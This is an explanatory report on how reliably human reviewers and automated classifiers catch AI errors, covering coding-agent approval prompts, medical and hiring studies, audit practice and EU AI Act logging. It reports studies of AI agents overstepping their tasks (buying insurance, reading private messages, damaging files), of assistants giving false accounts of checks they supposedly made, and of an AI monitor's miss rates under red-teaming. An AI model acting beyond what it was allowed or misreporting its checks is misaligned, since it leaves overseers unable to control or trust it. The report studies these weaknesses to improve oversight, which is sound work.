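Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how many AI mistakes a reviewer is likely to catch. Many of them use planted errors, which are known mistakes that researchers mix in with ordinary cases to see whether reviewers notice them. Reviewers' hit rate, the share of wrong outputs they rejected, was about one in seven in one experiment and three in five in another.

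### Approving a coding agent's commands

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software by running commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

To find out how closely people read the prompts, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, an AI model that judges each command before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands, or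 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting an employer's database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default. But its usage data suggest that real users are not very careful either. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that let almost any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

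The experiment has no published false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands that the testers or the classifier wrongly stopped. This rate matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides some of the missing data. It reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

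People did better in an experiment with ordinary consumers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

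One group of 34 people approved or refused each action separately. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%), a result Yan treats as exploratory. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which some of them may have wanted. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

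In a second group, an AI model let some actions run and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions to each of the 44 people in this group, who approved 142 of the 308 (46.1%). A third group wrote standing rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, which is a reason to give little weight to a reviewer's own impression of how much control she had.

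### Doctors and recruiters

Professionals reviewing AI advice in their own field also miss many errors, even when the advice helps them overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

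The study's counts also show how physicians did when CORA was wrong, which happened in 92 of 736 cases. In 48 of those, the physician started with the right answer and kept it 31 times (64.6%). In the other 44, the physician also started with a wrong answer, and none ended up with the right one. Physicians therefore gave the right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. The published figure of 64.6% is accurate, but it leaves out the 44 cases where physicians had little chance of catching CORA's error because they had made a mistake themselves.

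The cited sources made a large difference, though the number of cases was small. When physicians thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

Doctors trained to use AI can still miss its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those with unaltered suggestions. The averages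 cover all six cases, so the drop in the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that a certificate from such a course is poor evidence that its holder will notice errors.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures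 were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Human review improved the results in one large study of recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look at its list or skip it before searching the database themselves. Recruiters working without the list chose candidates more fairly by gender than the AI system did, and those who looked at the list first and then searched for more people made the fairest selections.

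This was not a randomised experiment. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's difficulty or industry, so some of the difference may come from the vacancies. Gender balance is also not the same as accuracy, because a balanced list can still omit the best applicant. The recruiters also did much more than approve or reject, viewing about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, and they could add people the system had missed. The Danish result is therefore weak support for review by the hiring manager who only approves rejections.

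### Why reviewers miss errors

The **volume** of prompts is the best-documented cause of missed mistakes. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, and many users turn prompts off because there are so many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, because approving each action could mean hundreds of prompts in a session.

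**Rare errors** are probably harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen fifty sound outputs has good reason to expect another. Reviewers did tend to do better in the experiments where mistakes were more common:

| Study | How often the AI output was wrong | How often reviewers avoided the error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians | 92 of 736 answers | 34% |
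| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | 12 of 50 suggestions | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Yan, consumers approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

The tasks differ so much that this pattern proves little by itself. Kaya and Bogers cite more direct evidence from a study by Dell'Acqua. In that study, experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI tool but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a better tool. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If that is right, a company that improves its AI system may make its reviewers worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

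**Uninformative prompts** can cause even an attentive reviewer to miss mistakes. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt was a request for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. This routine-looking command runs whatever code is in the file, which the prompt does not show. Prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. The hiring manager is in a similar position if she sees only a suitability score and doesn't open the application, however much time she has.

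The evidence on **time pressure** is thinner. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They said time pressure affected how closely they checked an agent's work, as did trust and the importance of the task. These are self-reports, not measurements of the errors they missed. More time doesn't fully solve the problem either. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than twelve minutes each, and the faulty suggestions still lowered their scores.

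**Seeing the AI system's answer first** changes how people judge the evidence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some people worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who received a recommendation accepted weaker evidence that a theme was present than people who worked alone. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendation lowered their standard of evidence just as much.

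Requiring reviewers to record their own answers before they see the AI output would show what they thought independently, but it doesn't stop them from then switching to a wrong answer. The dermatology physicians had all recorded their own answers first, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Explanations are not a reliable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

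### What a high approval rate can mean

Most of the prompts behind Anthropic's 97% approval rate were probably for safe, routine commands, as the company accepts. A perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of those, so the rate does not prove that users were not reading the prompts.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user who rejects only those ten has an approval rate of 99%. Another user, who rejects 30 commands at random out of impatience or by mistake, has an approval rate of 97%. The second user looks more critical but on average stops fewer than one of the ten dangerous commands.

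Users push back more when Claude presents a plan for approval, rejecting it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely, which is plausible. It shows at least that the same group of users doesn't approve everything by habit. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they want the work done differently.

A low rate of harm also doesn't show, by itself, that reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 readings, or 0.2% of all those made with AI help. That total includes readings in which the model was right, so a very accurate model could produce the same figure even if the pathologists accepted everything it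 suggested.

The hiring manager's approval rate therefore can't show whether she reviewed the applications. It is informative only if the firm also knows roughly how many recommendations were wrong. The testers' result is much stronger evidence than the 97% because they should have stopped all 1,053 commands.

### Citigroup's warnings

In 2024, UK financial regulators dealt with a similar weakness outside AI. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business had meant to sell shares worth $58 million, but an input error created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up warned the trader, but he could override it without scrolling down to read all the alerts. The rest of the order went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order.

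The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised the pop-up's design and the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. The firm could show that its system had warned a person who then chose to continue, but this did not excuse the firm, because it had built a warning that he could dismiss without reading.

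The case differs from AI review in that the trader was checking his own mistake, not a machine's. But the prompt had much the same fault as a coding agent's, and the controls that stopped most of the order did not require anyone to read anything.

### Should an automated check replace the reviewer?

If the only aim is to stop dangerous commands, Anthropic's experiment strongly supports replacing the reviewer with a classifier. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checking would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

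Some of the medical evidence supports this. In the dermatology study, CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of cases, by the same counts as before. The physicians scored 82.6% using their judgment, so they would have done better by always accepting CORA's answers. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI system alone.

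However, Anthropic compared its classifier with typical users, not careful ones. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of those actions were in the test only because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some of these errors in practice. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

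In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows best what she meant, so even a better classifier may need her confirmation.

The earlier classifier was a version of Claude supervising another Claude model, so the two could make the same mistakes, whereas a person would at least make different ones. Anthropic had an outside AI safety company, Apollo Research, attack the classifier with invented cases, and the improvements that followed cut its miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. Outside tests like this are better evidence than the developer's assurance, but they cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

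Catching errors is only one purpose of oversight, and for decisions about people it may not be the main one. If the hiring firm replaced its manager with a second AI model, it might well catch more mistakes, but the rejections would then be solely automated under UK data protection law. A rejected applicant may also want someone who can listen to an unusual explanation and take responsibility for the answer. These are good reasons to keep a person who does those things, but not one who approves everything unread and only gives the applicant the false impression that somebody considered her case.

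Much of the disagreement goes away if the automated check directs the reviewer's attention instead of replacing her. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a tool that looks for bias in individual hiring decisions and sends suspicious ones to a reviewer as "evidence for a person, not a verdict". The tool has to flag enough decisions to catch harm without flooding the reviewers.

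*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a version of this idea with 72 physicians, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each of its suggestions, based on the average judgment of three other AI models. These physicians still made the decisions themselves, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the note and how much from the rating.

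Flagging an action for review may not be enough for people to catch a mistake. In Yan's second group, the AI model referred every excessive action to the user, and people approved nearly half of them. The prompt described the action in the same neutral words as in the first group, whereas the physicians saw a rating of how far to trust each suggestion. This may partly explain the different results, although the tasks and the people were also very different.

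Zhong and colleagues propose changing what the person reviews. Their system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them, and asks permission along the way only for sensitive access. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The user would make one decision, informed by which files had changed, instead of dozens of poorly informed ones about cryptic commands. She could still accept the changes without looking.

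An automated check should do most of the reviewing for routine, high-volume actions like a coding agent's commands, because there is strong evidence that people review them badly. People are more useful where the right answer depends on what somebody wanted, or where the person affected is entitled to a human decision. A company that moves routine review to an automated check should also stop describing those actions as human-reviewed. It would need evidence that the automated check works, and separate evidence about the fewer cases that people still decide.

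## Which records would show that a reviewer did the work?

Auditors of company accounts faced this question long before AI. Companies rely on managers to review their figures for mistakes, and auditors have to judge whether those reviews work. The easiest evidence to collect is the manager's signature. Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, warned in *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (October 2013) that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

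The 2010 inspections of eight audit firms covered 309 audits of both a company's accounts and its internal controls. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion on the controls. One of the frequent faults was poor testing of managers' reviews.

### What auditors look for besides a signature

The PCAOB's staff give the example of a company with four branches. Each month, every branch's financial controller compares its expenses with last year's and with the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold that the chief financial officer has set, and the two of them discuss the results. An auditor who wants to know whether this review works should find out:

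- what figures the controller expected, and whether last year's accounts and the forecast were a sensible basis for expecting them;
- how large a difference had to be before the controller investigated it;
- what steps the controller took to investigate;
- what the controller concluded, and whether anyone corrected the errors;
- whether the controller and the chief financial officer had the competence and authority for the job.

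For some of the reviews, the auditor also repeats the comparison using the same information, to see whether it turns up the same problems.

The controller's expectation matters because she can't notice a surprising figure without some idea of what it should have been. Her threshold matters too, since if she investigates only very large differences, she will miss the ordinary ones however carefully she works.

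Three of the staff's other points apply equally to AI. An auditor can't conclude that a review works just because nobody has found an error in the accounts. If the reviewer relies on a report from a computer system, somebody has to test whether the report is complete and accurate. And a review that aims to detect errors is generally more precise than one that only identifies and explains differences. A reviewer who has to explain why an AI system refused an applicant will nearly always find an explanation, but she may do better if she has to look for reasons the refusal could be wrong.

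The 2013 alert gives the views of PCAOB staff and is not a rule. It was still on the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page in December 2025. The standard it interprets, Auditing Standard No. 5, is now AS 2201, and the PCAOB lists a version that takes effect on 15 December 2026.

### A record for a single decision

For example, a lender's AI system might recommend refusing 10,000 loan applications a month. A reviewer has to confirm or reverse each refusal before it goes out. The table shows what a useful record of one review might contain.

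| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| System version and output | Version 4.2 recommended refusal, mainly because the applicant's income had halved | What the reviewer was responding to |
| What the screen showed | A score, an AI summary, and links to bank statements and payslips | Whether she had the information she needed |
| What she opened | Bank statements at 10:02, payslips at 10:05 | Which documents she could have read |
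| Her own view before seeing the AI system's | "Approve: pay fell during parental leave and is back to normal" | Her judgement before the system could influence it |
| Final decision and reason | Approve: "the system treated leave pay as permanent income" | Whether she considered this applicant's circumstances |
| Time spent | 11 minutes | Whether she had time to read the file |
| Outcome | Loan offered that day; fault reported to the team that runs the system | Whether the review changed anything |

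The lender's software can fill in most of this automatically. The reviewer has to write only her first view and her reason.

Her first view serves the same purpose as the controller's expectation. Without it, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the system after thinking about the case or never formed an opinion. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish between a person who reaches a judgement independently of the machine and one who reaches it through the machine. They point out that the value of a human check often depends on which happened.

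But if the reviewer's queue contains only applications that the system would refuse, reviewers will know the recommendation even when it is hidden. The lender would have to mix in some applications that the system would approve. This means extra work, but the lender could do it for part of the queue and still learn a good deal. Suppose that, in one month, reviewers' first views differed from the system's in 400 cases, and they changed to the system's view in 390 of them. The lender's override rate would make it look as if reviewers hardly ever saw a problem, when they often saw one and then dropped it. They may have been right to drop it, but someone should check those cases.

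The lender should ask reviewers for reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing is quicker, and no reasons are recorded for the people most likely to complain. The best reasons include something from the file that was not in the AI system's output. A reviewer who had read only that output could write "Low score, refuse", but would find it harder to write "Repayments already take £1,150 of £1,900 monthly income, and the payslips show no recent rise" without opening the documents.

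If the reviewer read only an AI-written summary of the file, her review is no better than that summary. Someone therefore needs to compare a sample of summaries with the original documents, as an auditor would test a computer-generated report. The records should also show the system version, because an earlier test of the review may not hold after a model update. An assurance that the review still works isn't enough. The PCAOB's inspectors criticised auditors who had tested a high-risk review three to six months before the year end and then only asked whether anything had changed.

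More complicated systems need longer records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and decision to its effect, with an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. A reviewer at the end of several handoffs might judge the last step correctly without knowing that an earlier agent had attached the wrong person's bank statements.

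### Records about the organisation

Someone has to look at how the lender runs its reviews to tell whether the reviewer was free to disagree and had a realistic chance of doing the work, because a record of one decision can't show either.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that organisations often try to prove a reviewer did the work with an organisational chart. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she has authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, whom she can refer a problem to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

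A job description can give a reviewer **authority** to reverse a refusal, but reversals that managers let stand are better evidence of it. If a team leader quietly changed half of them back, the job description would be misleading. **Training** records should show what the reviewers learned about this system's faults and whether they learned it before making the decisions in question.

Workload records should include the staff rota, the number of cases in the queue, and any targets or bonuses for speed. Most of these are useful evidence because companies keep them for other reasons, such as paying people, and not to make the reviews look good.

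Finally, the lender should keep a dated account of **how managers responded to problems**. If a reviewer reported in May that the system misreads parental leave, the lender should be able to show who looked into it, what they changed, and whether the mistakes stopped. An entry such as "reviewer error, staff retrained" deserves some suspicion, because a lender that always blames the reviewer may never discover that the screen hid the payslips. *Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a paper by the PCAOB's staff on how audit firms should investigate their own failures, warns that choosing a cause from a list, or using prepopulated fields, is too limiting for complex problems.

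It also matters who examines these records. Under the US audit rules, people who test a control are less objective if they report to the person responsible for it. So the head of the lending team is a poor choice to judge whether her own team's reviews are genuine.

### Five reviewers and 10,000 refusals

Workload records can sometimes disprove a claim of human review without anyone opening a case. Suppose the lender has five reviewers, each with 150 hours a month for this work. Their combined 750 hours, spread over 10,000 refusals, allow 4.5 minutes per case.

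If a file takes 12 minutes to read, the team can have read at most 45,000 ÷ 12 = 3,750 files. At least 6,250 applicants were refused without a full reading, even if there is a signature beside every name. Reading every file would take 2,000 hours, more time than 13 people could provide.

The reviewers could read at most 3,750 cases if they spent every available minute reading, so the true number is probably lower. If they also take one minute to write up each case, the maximum falls to 3,461.

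The lender could reasonably object that not every file takes 12 minutes. Perhaps 4,000 of the applicants fail a simple requirement, such as a minimum age, which a reviewer can confirm in one minute. Those cases would take 4,000 minutes, leaving 41,000 minutes for the other 6,000 files. At 12 minutes each, the team could read 3,416 of them. That would bring the total to 7,416 proper reviews, but would still leave 2,584 applicants whose files nobody had time to read.

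So the result depends heavily on the reading time. If an average file took four minutes, the team could in principle read all 10,000, and the calculation would no longer be evidence against the lender. The lender should therefore measure the reading time before any dispute arises. It could time several people on a varied set of files, without a queue waiting, and ask them questions afterwards to check that they had taken in the contents.

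Like a very short review time, this arithmetic can disprove a claim of review but can't prove one. It also can't identify which applicants' files went unreviewed. An applicant could use it to cast doubt on the lender's general claim, but would need the record of her own case to find out whether anyone had opened her file. The lender would have to test a sample of the files reviewers did read to find out whether they caught any mistakes.

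The calculation is still one of the most useful checks for an outsider, because it needs only three numbers and no access to private files. The lender can also do it in advance. If its team can properly review 3,750 cases, the lender can hire more people, or accept that the other decisions are automated and treat them that way under data protection law.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used in recruitment. Four of its articles deal with oversight and logs, and they divide responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the lender is the deployer.

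- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people to identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.
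- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions, monitor how it operates, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with, in the words on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

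These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for lending and recruitment systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Only one standard, on quality management, has appeared so far, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

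The amendment left the wording of the four articles unchanged, but it lets the European Union limit the logging and oversight requirements for AI in some regulated products where other safety laws give at least equivalent protection. It also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A lender could therefore meet the literacy duty with a general course and still breach Article 26, once it applies, by assigning oversight to someone who doesn't understand the lending system.

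#### What the logs would leave unproved

A log of the time, the system version, the input data, the recommendation and the reviewer's confirmation would be valuable because it would make it much harder for anyone to later change the account of what the system did and when. But Article 12 does not expressly require the lender's system to record which documents the reviewer opened, what she thought before she saw the recommendation, or why she agreed with it.

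The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Generally, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the logs must identify them. These logging rules don't require an account of how those people compared the images, and the second name adds evidence only if that person did not simply follow the first.

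The retention period may also be too short. An applicant refused a loan in January might complain in September and find that the lender had lawfully deleted the logs. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs under financial services rules, which may require a longer period. A company that expects to defend its decisions should keep the records for as long as people can challenge those decisions. Both duties cover only logs under a company's control, so a lender whose vendor holds the logs should secure access to them in the contract.

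The lender could therefore comply with the logging rules and still be unable to prove that anyone had reviewed a particular refusal. Proving that would also require a record of what the reviewer did. In its draft guidance, the UK regulator similarly asks organisations to document how a person was involved.

### How a detailed record can mislead

More detailed records are harder to fake, but people do fake them. Auditors know the documentation rules well, yet some have rewritten their files before showing them to an inspector. The PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight* page, whose latest listed case is from February 2017, lists 33 disciplinary orders for failing to cooperate with inspections and 28 connected with investigations. Most involved improperly altered documents. Through these orders, the regulator had struck off 18 firms and barred 45 people.

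Bramwell's *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes* describes an audit partner who created, changed and backdated working papers, then gave them to inspectors without disclosing what he had done. The regulator barred him permanently and fined him $10,000.

**Notes written later** can be honest and useful, since a reviewer may remember a detail the next day. The danger is that someone writes the note after a complaint, when they know what the record needs to contain. To limit this, the US audit rules set a deadline for completing the file. After it, auditors may add material but not delete any, and they must record who made each addition, when and why. The regulator has since cut the deadline from 45 days to 14, partly because this "reduces the window of opportunity for improper alteration", according to a Federal Register notice (2024). The lender can be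 much stricter and close the record when the refusal goes out. It should keep a copy that neither the reviewers nor their managers can edit.

A deadline doesn't help if the note was false from the start, and AI makes false notes very easy to write. A reviewer could ask a chatbot for a convincing reason for each refusal, with details from the file, and approve the result unread. The record would then contain the items in the table above without any human judgement behind them.

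*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a written account of checks can be worth as evidence. The researchers asked five AI models to check another assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Many of the recommendations came with a description of the checks the assistant had supposedly made, which the researchers had generated from templates. The most elaborate version stated that the assistant had specifically re-examined the requirement in question, even when the recommendation violated it. Chen and colleagues call such a description "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence".

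The AI checkers rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations despite the false descriptions, but they could always see the customer review that revealed the mistake. Someone who audits the lender's notes should likewise read each note alongside the application it describes.

The longer descriptions also made some models more likely to flag correct recommendations. The most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no description to 96% with the most detailed ones. The experiment did not involve notes written by people, so it is only indirect evidence about auditing human reviewers. Still, a lender that uses AI to grade its reviewers' notes should check that the AI is not penalising the people who write the most.

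The lender can guard against AI-written notes by recording whether a person or an AI system drafted the text and keeping both the draft and the edits. AI help with spelling does no harm, but if AI drafted the reason itself, the lender should not treat it as evidence of what the reviewer thought. The lender can also compare the note with the list of documents the reviewer opened, since a reason that cites a payslip she never looked at probably came from somewhere else. Asking her about a few recent cases without warning is another good test, although nobody can remember all of several hundred files.

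**Idle time** can also inflate the record, because software that measures how long a case stays open will count a phone call or a lunch break as review. The lender can stop the clock after a period without activity, or when the reviewer switches to another program. But someone reading a two-page letter may not touch the mouse for several minutes, so a strict timer would undercount careful readers. It is safer to treat the time a case was open as the most that the reviewer can have spent on it. The lender should also add up each reviewer's times for the day. If they total eleven hours in a seven-hour shift, the reviewer must have had several cases open at once.

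**Stock phrases** tend to appear when a form requires the reviewer to type something before she can continue. After a few hundred cases, she may paste "file reviewed, agree with recommendation" into every box. Software can find repeated text, but repetition alone is weak evidence of a fault. If 600 applicants were refused because their existing debts were too high, 600 similar reasons would be natural. It is more useful to check whether the phrase is true of each file. If the sentence about high debts appears on the record of an applicant who has none, nobody checked it against that applicant's file.

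A longer form would probably make this worse, because every compulsory box takes time away from reading. Even one minute of writing for each of the 10,000 refusals would take 167 of the team's 750 hours. The lender might do better to ask for one specific fact in most cases, and for a full explanation in a smaller number picked at random after the reviewer has decided. A reviewer who didn't know which cases would need an explanation would have a reason to read all of them properly.

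None of these safeguards is reliable alone. They are stronger together because anyone inventing a review must make the note agree with the documents opened, the recorded time, the staff rota and the application. For example, a manager who adds a reason months later may forget that the reviewer was on holiday on the recorded review date.

### The cost to reviewers' privacy

The same records allow an employer to watch its reviewers closely. They show when each person started work, how fast she read, when she paused, and how often she disagreed with the system or changed her mind. Data protection law applies to this information because it is about identifiable employees. The lender needs a proper justification for collecting it and should not collect more than the purpose requires.

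Recording what happens inside the review software is usually enough. A record that the reviewer opened the payslips helps show that she did her job, but webcam footage of her face adds little, since people can look at a page without reading it. The lender should also limit who can see individual records, and delete the minute-by-minute detail once the deadline for challenging a decision has passed.

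The AI Act may also apply if the lender uses AI to score its reviewers from their activity logs. The Act classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, so the lender might have to arrange human oversight of that scoring system too.

Close monitoring can also make the reviews worse. Reviewers will learn to approve quickly if managers use the timings to rank them by speed, and to agree with the system if managers question every reversal but never an agreement. The lender should tell staff what it records and why, and keep the records out of routine performance rankings. It can't promise never to use them for discipline, because a reviewer who approves hundreds of refusals without reading them is failing at her job.

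Reviewers should also have access to their own records. If the lender blames one of them for a bad refusal, she may need those records to show that she had only four and a half minutes to review a file that takes twelve minutes.

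## How can sampling and planted errors show whether review works?

A loan reviewer can open every document, write an honest reason and still confirm a wrong refusal. To find out how often this happens, the lender has to test the reviewers' decisions. It can have an independent person decide a random sample of cases again, or put known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

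### Deciding a sample again

Suppose the lender draws 300 cases at random from the refusals its reviewers confirmed last month, and gives them to a credit specialist who doesn't report to the head of the reviewing team. She reads each file and makes her own decision, without seeing the reviewer's answer or the AI system's recommendation. The lender also has to mix in some approved applications, so that she can't assume every case was refused.

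The lender should draw the sample only after the reviewers have finished, so nobody can take extra care over the cases in it. If the specialist disagrees with a reviewer, either could be right, so a third person should settle the case. If the refusal was wrong, the lender should correct it and look for others like it.

Now suppose the specialist finds no errors. Some refusals outside the sample may still be wrong, and a short calculation shows how many. Let p be the share of confirmed refusals that are wrong. A case drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, so all n cases in the sample are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a sample would come out clean only 5% of the time:

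(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the *rule of three*, finding no errors in 300 sampled cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. For a lender with 10,000 cases a month, that still allows up to about 100 wrong decisions a month.

At 12 minutes a file, the specialist needs 60 hours to check 300 cases. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 cases without an error, which would take her 600 hours. Finding errors raises the limit to about 1.6% for one error in 300 cases and about 2.6% for three.

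The rule also assumes that the specialist recognises every error. If she notices only 60% of wrong refusals, the true rate could be as high as 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. Even a large panel can miss the same error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. One biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI system caught the mistake, but all twelve human experts had accepted the explanation.

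#### Sampling by risk group

A random sample with no errors can still miss a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 refusals went to people who had recently been on parental leave, and the lender knows that its system sometimes misreads their income. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 decisions were right, the upper limit on the error rate for this group would be about 18%, or 90 people.

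The lender could instead draw 100 cases from this group and 200 from the other 9,500, but it would then have to weight the results by group size. Suppose the specialist finds ten errors among the 100 and two among the 200. The unweighted error rate is 12 in 300, or 4%. Scaled up to the full groups, the estimate is 50 wrong refusals in the small group and 95 in the large one, for a total of 145, or about 1.5%. The lender should report the group figures too, because a 10% error rate for recent parents is a serious problem whatever the average.

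#### Why agreements need checking

The errors a reviewer let through are all among the cases where she agreed with the system, so checking the cases where she overrode it can't reveal them. Overrides are easier to check because there are fewer of them, and each one changed an outcome, but they show only whether she was right to step in.

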